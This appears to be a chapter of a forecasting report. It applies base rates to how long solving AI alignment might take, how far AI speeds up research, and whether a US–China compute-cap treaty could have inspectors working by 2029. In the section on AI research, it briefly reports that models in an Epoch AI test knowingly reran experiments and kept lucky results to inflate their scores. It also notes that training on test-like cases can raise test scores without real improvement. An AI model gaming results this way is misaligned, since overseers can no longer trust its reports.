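When a pathway requires a discovery, it is harder to test than when it requires a build-out. A checker can use the size of a planned wind farm to work out how fast the industry would have to grow, but a discovery has no size, and the thing that researchers are looking for may not exist. Records of how long past breakthroughs took also mostly cover searches that succeeded, because scientists who try an idea and fail often publish nothing. Kazlou and colleagues could count abandoned carbon capture projects because companies had announced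 them.

### Counting the years without success

The simplest estimate uses only the length of the search so far. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for it. After n years without success:

chance of success next year = 1/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession treats the yearly chance p of a breakthrough as constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 initially equally likely. Each year without a breakthrough makes high values of p less likely, and after n such years the expected value of p is 1/(n + 2). The chance of a breakthrough within the next m years is then m/(n + m + 1).

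For example, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859. At the start of 2026 it had gone 166 full years without a proof, so the rule gave a 1/168 (0.6%) chance that someone would prove it that year.

The weakness of the rule shows at n = 0, where it gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a number that the forecaster has to justify. Davidson wanted the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, by 2036. The method has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the year the search began, what counts as a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. With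 one virtual success, a first-trial chance of f and one trial a year, the formula becomes:

chance of success within m years = m/(n + m + 1/f − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. If the search for AGI began in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, it had failed 64 times by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of success from 2021 to 2036, while an f of 1/300 gives 4%. Davidson, who also counted trials in other ways, settled on about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% for other plausible inputs.

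That now looks low compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but Davidson deliberately left out nearly everything known about AI itself. He meant the result as a starting point for people who would then look at the evidence.

The same formula can give a rough chance of solving alignment by 2040, but it needs a starting year, and there are several candidates. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. The organisation now called MIRI was founded in 2000. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, brought the subject to many mainstream AI researchers.

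| Clock starts | Failed years by the end of 2026 | Chance by 2040, Laplace's rule | Chance by 2040, f = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66 | 17% | 8% |
| 2000 | 26 | 34% | 10% |
| 2016 | 10 | 56% | 11% |

Laplace's rule gives better odds the later the starting year, so a young field looks promising just because it has had little time to fail. If the first-trial chance, f, is low, the starting year hardly matters, but the estimate depends mostly on the choice of f. An f of 1/100 is only an illustration. Nobody has a good way to measure how hard alignment looked before anyone had tried it, and people disagree about what would count as solving it.

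The choice of trial can matter even more. Suppose the checker counts years of researchers' work instead of calendar years. After a long search without success, Laplace's rule gives roughly even odds of success by the time the total effort has doubled, because n/(2n + 1) is close to a half. Doubling the total takes as long as the whole search so far if the number of researchers is constant, but it may take only a few years if the field is growing quickly. AI could change the estimate in the same way if it lets researchers do more work in a year.

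### From demonstration to use

There is more evidence on how long inventions take once they work in a laboratory, because those that reached this point have left records. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found that energy technologies took from 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use. The formative phase accounts for much of that time. Solar power is at the slow end. Bell Labs showed the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and solar power did not supply 1% of the world's electricity until about 2015.

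Energy is a poor guide for alignment, though, because a training method is software. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly picking the better of two video clips. OpenAI used the same idea to train its language models to follow instructions, and made those models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, four and a half years later. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and three months later it released Claude, a chatbot trained that way.

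Two successful methods are too few to establish a typical speed, but they suggest that a company can adopt a new alignment method within a few years, and sometimes within months. Both methods made the products better, so the companies had a commercial reason to hurry. A method that made models safer but slower or less capable might spread only if a law required it, and then the time that past laws have taken would be a better guide to how fast it would spread.

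### Crash programmes

People who think alignment could be solved quickly often call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. A crash programme like this is a large, urgent effort with a fixed goal, and the famous ones were very fast. The table compares three of them with three that failed or stalled. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Period | Approximate cost | Already known at the start | Result |
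|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 to July 1945 (2.9 years) | $2 billion | Nuclear fission, discovered in 1938 | Atomic bomb |
| Apollo | May 1961 to July 1969 (8.2 years) | $25 billion | Large rockets; human spaceflight, just achieved | Moon landing |
| COVID-19 vaccines, United States | January to December 2020 (0.9 years) | $18 billion | How to deliver mRNA; which viral protein to target | Two authorised vaccines |
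| Nuclear-powered aircraft, United States | 1946 to 1961 (15 years) | $1 billion | Working reactors | Cancelled |
| Fifth Generation computers, Japan | 1982 to 1992 (10 years) | $400 million | Programming languages based on logic | Ended far short of its goals |
| HIV vaccine | 1984 to now (42 years) | No single budget | The virus that causes AIDS | None yet |

In the three successes, scientists had made the basic discovery before the work received large-scale funding. Physicists already knew that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy, and the first controlled chain reaction followed four months after the US Army set up its atomic bomb project. The bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission.

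Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to develop, while the previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Moderna settled on its design within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. It could do so because researchers had found in 2005 how to stop the immune system from reacting badly to mRNA, and had learned from earlier coronaviruses how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Nearly all of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. The United States government paid companies to make doses before the trials had finished, so that testing and manufacturing, which normally happen in sequence, could overlap.

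The search for an HIV vaccine shows how long research can take when a key discovery is missing. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Decades of well-funded, urgent research have still not produced a licensed one. Scientists knew that the immune system could beat COVID-19 because most people recover from it, but almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so vaccine designers had no successful immune response to copy. HIV also mutates very quickly.

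Programmes based on known science also failed sometimes. Reactors already worked in 1946, but engineers never developed radiation shielding for the crew that was light enough for a practical nuclear-powered aircraft. President Kennedy cancelled the aircraft programme in March 1961, two months before he asked Congress to commit to a moon landing.

The right precedent for a "Manhattan Project for alignment" depends on how much researchers already know. If they have a method that works and needs only scale and engineering, a few years is a reasonable estimate. If they are still looking for a discovery equivalent to fission, the crash programmes offer little evidence that more money would speed up the search. Six hand-picked cases can't prove this pattern, but anyone who cites the Manhattan Project should be able to name the equivalent discovery that alignment researchers have already made.

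### AI and open problems in mathematics

All of these rates come from a time when people did the research, and in 2026 AI made some of them out of date. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

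One event with a 0.6% chance is weak evidence about Laplace's rule, because some unlikely events will happen when there are many chances for them. A fairer test uses a list of problems written down in advance, which avoids survivorship bias. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, and the seven had been open for a combined 157 years or so. At that rate, the other six would have produced about 0.04 solutions in 2026. AI helped to produce two, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI released in September. Even if the true rate had been five times higher, the chance of two or more solutions in one year would have been about one in sixty.

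In computer science, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. The speed-ups are tiny, but many researchers had relied on the assumption that none were possible. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades, and credited the main ideas to AI.

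### AI research on AI

The record in AI research is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method, which trains an AI on its own earlier mistakes. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and a strong existing method to improve on.

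Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, and their notes show they were aware that this would inflate their scores. Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still didn't match the human method. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them.

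This was a single task, and better models have appeared since. But Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found something similar with a different method. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

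Even so, AI is speeding up AI research overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

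Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Better models come partly from more computing power, which is growing no faster than before, so research has to move 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research progress rises with the square root of labour, so that speed-up takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

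Under Cotra's assumption about labour and computing, researchers who worked ten times faster but had no more computing power for their experiments would shorten a 20-year search to a little over six years (20 ÷ √10), not two.

AI may perform worse in real work than in laboratory tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that benchmarks suggest models can complete with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

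### Which kind of problem alignment is

The Riemann hypothesis and Epoch AI's task both had a clear measure of success, but success is easier to verify for the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean proof either passes or fails, and the checking program is very hard to fool, while a training experiment gives a noisy score that a model can raise by trying again until it gets lucky. Experiments also use computing power, which limits the number of attempts.

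Models do even worse on tasks where people have to judge the result. In November 2026, METR repeated its tests with more open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This matters for alignment because designing tests of AI models is a large part of alignment work.

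Alignment research seems closer to these harder cases, judging mainly by its own findings. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour. Their scores on the test improved, but they did no better on separate audits, so a researcher, human or AI, who optimised for the test would have reported a success. The same study gives some grounds for optimism, because training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on a quite different test to about zero. But Lindsey (2026), in an *Interpretability team priorities update* from Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

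Alignment methods also have two problems that proofs don't: they have to work on future models more capable than any available for testing, and a capable model might behave well only while it believes someone is testing it.

Some parts of the field, such as building a monitor that catches planted sabotage, have clear measures of success, and AI could speed those up a lot. Someone may also find a way to state alignment problems so precisely that a computer can check the answers, or models may get better at judgement as quickly as they did at mathematics. A year ago few people expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so confident claims about what it can't do next deserve suspicion.

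A checker can allow for this by putting a range of speed-ups into the base rate. If AI doubles the pace of alignment research, the 14 years to 2040 count as 28 years of searching. Counting from 2000 with f at 1/100, the chance of success by 2040 rises from 10% to 18%. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives 11% to 25%, although METR measured progress in capabilities, and alignment research may speed up less. Laplace's rule gave 34% for the same starting year with no help from AI, so the initial guess about how hard the problem is still matters more than the speed-up.

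## Testing an AI roadmap from start to finish

Suppose a campaign group proposes an agreement to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The parties would be the United States, China and the main chip-producing states (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips). Work would start in January 2027, and 36 months later, by the end of 2029, governments would have registered their chips and inspectors would be visiting data centres. The plan resembles MIRI's draft treaty and the deal in *AI 2040*.

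### Fixing the target

"Inspectors would be visiting" could describe very different amounts of work. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments accept continuous on-site checks at every declared cluster, and the inspecting body is allowed to slow the connections between chips to tell ordinary use from training. The commentary compares this with American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless government meat inspectors are present. The test below sets a much easier target, requiring only that inspectors have made their first visits and can compare their findings with a register of the large data centres. A plan that misses this target will also miss the treaty's.

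The register is the reason to include the chip-producing states. Scher and Thiergart describe one that is updated with every sale to record the chip's new owner and location, and sellers are the obvious people to report those details. Including Taiwan is complicated because it makes most of the advanced chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. The IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear sites are a partial precedent for getting around this, since Taiwan is not a member.

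The starting date is generous. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced its launch in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentions only an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Neither government has agreed to negotiate a cap. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* even recommends that the two sides use such talks to tell each other how they assess and reduce particular risks, rather than to negotiate.

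Turning a conversation into a negotiation can take years. Almost seven years passed between Ireland first raising nuclear non-proliferation at the UN and the first American draft of the NPT. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, an earlier forecast of how long an AI agreement would take, counts the time until leaders grasp the danger as a separate stage. The test leaves out that stage and starts counting on 1 January 2027, as the plan does.

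### Adding up the months

The plan has four steps. Each gets a typical duration and a fast one, taken from the reference cases in earlier sections where such cases exist.

| Step | Can start | Typical | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a text | January 2027 | 42 months (median of the nine treaties) | 12 months (landmine treaty) |
| Bring it into force | When the text is finished | 20 months (median of the eight with a text) | 11 months (Paris Agreement) |
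| Register the chips | When the agreement is in force | 12 months | 4 months |
| Build an inspectorate | When the text is finished | 30 months (EU AI Office, from creation to enforcement) | 7 months (American missile inspectors) |

The medians are Kaplan–Meier estimates, which include unfinished treaties. The registration figures are weaker than the others because they come from Scher and Thiergart's estimate and the draft treaty's 120-day deadline, not from any past register.

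When one step has to wait for another, their durations add. When two steps can run side by side, only the longer one counts. Here, ratification has to wait for the text and registration for ratification. The inspectorate can grow while governments ratify, as the organisations for chemical weapons and nuclear tests did under their preparatory commissions. So:

finish = text + the longer of (ratification + registration) and (inspectorate)

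- Typical: 42 + the longer of 32 and 30 = 74 months, or the end of February 2033
- Fast: 12 + the longer of 15 and 7 = 27 months, or the end of March 2029

At typical speeds the plan is more than three years late. At fast speeds it finishes nine months early.

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, because a delay to any step on it delays the whole project. For a typical treaty, it runs from the text through ratification to registration. The US Government Accountability Office advises in *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* that this chain should have no breaks or large gaps of unaccounted time. A roadmap that goes from "dialogue" to "treaty" without a step for opening negotiations has such a gap.

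Shortening one step can shift the critical path to another. If the American president joined without the Senate and the other governments found similar shortcuts, ratification would take no time. That would remove 20 months from the path but bring the finish forward by only two, to the end of 2032, because the inspectorate would then be the slowest part.

Starting work early helps more. If every government builds its own register and trains its own inspectors during the talks, both are ready by the time the agreement enters into force, after 62 months. But even if ratification also took no time, a typical negotiation of 42 months would end in June 2030, half a year after the deadline, so planners cannot meet the deadline by shortening the other steps alone.

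The problem with the fast case is different: no single real agreement was this fast at every step. The landmine treaty went ahead without the great powers, the Paris Agreement let countries choose their own targets, and the missile inspectors already had a list of the sites. Of the nine treaties, the fastest that depended on the great powers was the Montreal Protocol, which took 30 months to reach a text. Using that figure with the other fast durations gives a total of 45 months, ending in September 2030. The plan passes only if the landmine treaty is a fair comparison, which it isn't for a US–China agreement.

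Ratification could take less than the 11 months in the table, since the missile treaty took six and the Partial Test Ban Treaty about two. If the text takes 30 months and ratification two, the process would still take 37 months, because the inspectorate needs seven months after the text is done. That misses the deadline by a month, even with every remaining step at record speed.

### Combining the chances

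Suppose the planners revise the schedule so that each step has a deadline that half of the comparable cases would have met. Each step then has an even chance of being on time. The chance that all four are on time depends on whether they share causes. If the steps are independent, the chance is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If a single cause decides all four, such as whether the two presidents really want the agreement, the steps succeed or fail together and the chance is 50%.

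The true figure lies between those, and a simple model can show roughly where. The model assumes that the political climate is equally likely to be good or bad, and that every step is more likely to be on time in a good one. Each step still has a 50% chance of being on time overall.

| Chance that a step is on time in a good climate | In a bad climate | Chance that all four are on time |
|---|---|---|
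| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 30% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% | 21% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The treaties offer a little evidence about which row is realistic. Among the six that have entered into force, those that took longer to negotiate mostly also took longer to ratify, with a rank correlation of 0.6 (1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). Adding the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which was negotiated quickly but whose ratification has stalled, lowers the correlation to about 0.3. The model's row with 80% and 20% corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 between any two steps, so around 20% seems reasonable. That is nearer to the independent case than to the other extreme.

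There are also reasons to expect a weak link. Political will helps with the text, ratification and the inspectorate's budget, but it doesn't reveal where the small clusters are or make experienced engineers apply to be inspectors. But seven treaties are too few to establish a correlation, and they cover only two of the four steps. An event that frightened both governments might speed up every step at once and move the plan towards the bottom of the table.

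The calculation slightly underestimates the chance that consecutive steps finish on time, because a step that finishes early leaves more time for the next. But it also errs in the other direction by giving each step its median duration, which doesn't fit in the 36-month plan, since the typical text alone would take longer than that.

### Why parallel steps finish late

Time saved on one branch of a plan is usually lost where branches meet, because the next step has to wait for the slowest branch. Planners call this merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test before it can open. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. Adding a heating test with the same odds lowers the chance to 22%. Each contractor can honestly report that their own test will probably be on time,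 even though the opening will probably be late.

Real projects have far more than three branches. GAO found that in early 2011 the schedule for a new US Coast Guard ship had 3,920 activities left, and the latest programme review had identified one risk. The milestone that most worried officials was already five days behind, and 57 preceding activities converged on it.

The AI agreement has this problem right after the text is agreed. One branch (ratification, then registration) typically takes 32 months and the other (the inspectorate) takes 30. Suppose each branch independently takes either 24 or 40 months, with equal chances, for an average of 32. Both take 24 months only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the wait is 40 months. The average wait is then 36 months (0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 40), four months longer than the average for either branch. Adding a third branch, such as each country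 passing the laws that let inspectors in, raises it to 38 months.

Using the average duration for every step therefore gives a finish date that is too early. Under these assumptions, the estimate above rises from 74 months to about 78. The difference is largest when the branches take about the same time, as they do here. If one branch is clearly slower, the others rarely affect the finish date.

Parallel work is still well worth doing, because the four steps would take 104 months one after another. But a planner who overlaps steps should expect to save less time than the schedule shows.

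### The rival plan

A plan that looks difficult may still be the best one available, so a checker should test the alternatives the same way. The obvious one is a national regulator in the United States, which would not need other countries to sign on. Three bills before Congress in late 2026 would create one, and the SAFE AI Act is the most useful comparison because it could produce a similar cap. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Computing power is one of the main inputs. The bill's sponsors also promise civil penalties and would leave states free to set stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

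This plan's two steps are to pass the law and to get the regulator working, and the draft allows 18 months for the second. The typical case for the first step is the EU's AI Act, which took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. A fast American case is the Dodd–Frank Act on banking. The Obama administration proposed it in June 2009, after the financial crisis, and it became law 13 months later. The consumer protection bureau it created opened a year after that, so 18 months for an AI regulator isn't absurd.

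| | International agreement | US regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at typical speeds | February 2033 | September 2031 |
| Finish at fast speeds | March 2029 | July 2029 |
| Number of steps | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that all steps are on time, if each has 80% in a good climate and 20% in a bad one | 21% | 34% |
| Computing power within reach | All the parties' declared chips | Chips in the United States and American developers |

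In the table, the fast agreement finishes before the fast regulator only because its timeline uses the landmine treaty's pace. If the text takes 30 months, as the Montreal Protocol's did, the agreement finishes in September 2030, more than a year after the regulator. The regulator is faster in every other comparison in the table, but at typical speeds it also finishes after the end of 2029.

Its fast case is also fragile. If the regulator took 30 months to start enforcing, as the EU AI Office did, it would be ready in July 2030. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, finds a similar weakness in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. It argues that a check before release is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. It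 also argues that with roughly five frontier companies to watch, government testers could be faster than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. That favours the SAFE AI Act, which relies on government evaluators, over the two other bills, which rely on independent organisations.

California is a smaller example. It passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in 2025, and a year later officials were still deciding how to implement it (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

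The main risk to this plan is that Congress never passes the law. The 13- and 39-month figures both come from bills that became law, so they have survivorship bias. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law, although most of the bills introduced never had serious backing. The FRONTIER Act shows how a bill can start fast and then stall. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), only seven weeks after a discussion draft, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. But by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed their committees and none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and a Republican president would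 have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

Part of the regulator works early, a clear advantage that the finish dates don't show. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law. At Dodd–Frank's speed, that would be early 2028. The international plan delivers nothing enforceable until the agreement takes effect, in November 2028 even in the fast case.

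An American cap would cover most of the world's AI chips, but it can't bind China. If Scher and colleagues are right about how fast other countries catch up, the cap would provide a head start of only about two years. That may be worth having, but whether it is worth as much as an agreement depends on how people use the time, which we can't learn from historical durations.

The two plans also support each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI, and that an agreement will last only if both sides have counterparts who can define thresholds and speak for their governments. An American regulator would be one of those counterparts. If China built its own, and both had registers and inspectors ready before ratification ended, the typical finish date for the agreement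 would be February 2032 instead of February 2033. So a government that doubts the treaty can start on the regulator without giving up on the treaty.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events and build a record of their accuracy. In June 2026, its forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The plan's deadline is a year later, but having inspectors at work is much harder than reaching an agreement.

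Other questions on the site show how much the wording matters.

| Event | Snapshot | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Both are parties to such a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Both are parties to such a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% |

The figures for signing come from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, and those for being parties come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. Part of the gap may be due to the months between the snapshots or to who happened to answer, since only 19 people had forecast the signing question. But we would expect a gap like this from the history of ratification.

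In March 2026, traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, put the chance of an international moratorium on the most advanced AI by the end of 2033 at 23%. Under the rules of the market, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AI development*, a moratorium must have real enforcement, such as inspections or control of chips. Very few people had traded on it, so one enthusiast could have moved the price.

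Experts are no more hopeful. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how the world would govern AI by 2035. They saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, but more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with AI, which also counts against the rival plan.

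One of the nine treaties, or 11%, entered into force within three years of work on it starting. The forecasts for 2030 put the chance of being a party to any AI treaty, including ones much weaker than the plan's, at 16% to 19%. These numbers are roughly similar, although the forecasters may have had the same history in mind. All the forecasts predate the September 2026 summit, and new ones might well be higher.

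Such forecasts are more useful to a campaigner choosing where to spend money than to a president's adviser, because a president's decision to open talks would change the odds.

### Which inputs change the verdict

A checker can find out which durations matter by changing one at a time and seeing how far the finish date moves. The middle column of this table starts from the typical case and makes one step fast. The right-hand column starts from the fast case and makes one step typical. The deadline is the end of December 2029.

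| Step changed | Finish if only this step is fast | Finish if only this step is typical |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a text | August 2030 | September 2031 |
| Bring it into force | December 2032 | December 2029 |
| Register the chips | December 2032 | November 2029 |
| Build an inspectorate | February 2033 | June 2030 |

The text has the largest effect on timing in both columns. Making it fast saves two and a half years, while making any other step fast saves two months at most. Speeding up any one step is not enough for the typical plan to meet its deadline. The fast plan misses its deadline if either the text or the inspectorate takes the typical time, but still narrowly meets it if ratification or registration is slow.

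The first priority in improving the plan is therefore to shorten the negotiation. One way is to settle less in the text, as the negotiators in Moscow did in 1963 when they left out underground tests. The parties could begin with the largest data centres, which hold nearly all of the relevant computing power, and leave small clusters for a later protocol. The next priority is the inspectorate, which governments can start building before there is any agreement, at a modest cost if the talks fail.

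The durations vary in quality. The nine treaties show that three years is unusually quick, but they are too few to estimate how unusual. If they are a random sample and one of them was that quick, the 95% range for the true share of treaties that quick is from under 1% to 48%. The inspectorate's typical duration comes from a single European office that regulates companies by law and has never had to enter a rival's data centre.

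Two inputs have no historical cases. Nobody has compiled a complete national register of AI chips, so the four- and twelve-month figures are expert guesses. The United States and China have also never negotiated a bilateral arms control treaty with inspections, and the NPT and missile talks used as substitutes here were between different governments with much longer experience of bargaining over weapons. A probability for the whole plan would hide both gaps, so it is better to report the finish dates and the reasons for them.

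The starting date is the only input that anyone can observe. Even with record speed at every step, the plan has only nine months to spare, so it will miss its deadline if the governments have not opened negotiations by October 2027.

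## What to conclude when a required speed has no precedent

When no reference case has matched the speed a pathway needs, how much that proves depends on the number of cases. Suppose each comparable case has the same chance p of going fast enough, independently of the others. The chance that none of n cases does so is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that the record leaves reasonably open:

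highest p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

None of the 43 fossil fuel declines that Vinichenko and colleagues studied was as fast as the decline that almost half of the 1.5°C scenarios need for coal in Asia, but the probability of a decline that fast could still be as high as 7%. None of the nine treaties entered into force within two years, but with so few cases, the probability of a treaty doing so could be as high as 28%.

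Most past transitions were not attempts to move as fast as possible. Governments that gave up oil-fired power after the oil crises wanted secure electricity and had no climate deadline. The lack of a precedent therefore makes a plan doubtful but doesn't rule it out, and its supporters have to explain why it will move faster than past cases.

### Will the future be different?

The usual argument for an unprecedented speed is that times have changed. Jewell and Cherp accept that the future will differ from the past, and see no obvious way to settle how far past experience should constrain scenarios. But they point out that policy, falling costs and latecomers' advantages also shaped the past. This narrows the dispute, because a factor that already helped the reference cases can justify a higher speed only if it is stronger than it was then.

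Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and the typical national peak of 0.6 percentage points a year already reflects much of that fall. Someone who expects faster growth because panels are getting cheaper has to show that the next price cut will remove an obstacle that the last one didn't. Obstacles can also grow, for instance as good sites run out.

Forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Early forecasters expected much more nuclear power than the world built, and later ones expected solar panels to stay much more expensive than they did. Between 2015 and 2023 solar panels got cheaper and governments adopted the Paris Agreement, yet PROLONG's hindcasts, which relied on earlier growth patterns, came within a percentage point of the outcome.

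The danger of AI does not by itself show that leaders would negotiate an AI treaty faster than past treaties, because they negotiated the NPT and the nuclear test bans under the threat of nuclear war. A campaigner who argues that leaders will hurry because AI could kill everyone would need evidence that fear of AI is stronger than fear of nuclear war was, or that it will move governments that fear of nuclear war did not.

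### Green hydrogen and the appeal to emergencies

Another argument is that people move much faster in an emergency. Researchers have tested this for green hydrogen, a fuel made by splitting water with renewable electricity in machines called electrolysers. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies, the European Union set a target of making 10 million tonnes a year by 2030. That takes about 100 gigawatts (GW) of electrolysers, and the world had 0.6 GW in 2021.

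Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, simulated the growth of electrolysers with a modified S-curve:

capacity next year = C + b × C × (1 − C/M)

C is this year's capacity, b is the early growth rate, and M is the size of the market, which rises each year because hydrogen, unlike electricity, has few buyers or pipelines yet. The team ran the model 10,000 times, varying the starting capacity and b. One set of runs took b from wind and solar between 1995 and 2010, when they grew fastest. The other took it from 11 technologies that grew unusually fast, including American aircraft and ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones.

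| European Union | Growth like wind and solar | Growth like the exceptional cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average early growth rate | 50% a year | 126% a year |
| 0.92 GW (the average start in 2023) by 2030, ignoring the size of the market | 16 GW | 277 GW |
| Chance of 100 GW by 2030 | 0.2% | 49% |
| Median year in which construction peaks | About 2040 | Before 2035 |

The second row shows why the odds differ so much. Growing from 0.92 GW to 100 GW in seven years requires 95% annual growth, about double the first rate and well below the second.

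The 49% needs careful reading because a few wartime products pull the average up. Only American wartime production grew by more than 100% a year, while the other technologies on the list, including smartphones, grew more slowly. Odenweller and colleagues left out COVID-19 vaccinations, which spread even faster, as an outlier. All the technologies on the list succeeded, and the team assumed steady policy support in both sets of runs.

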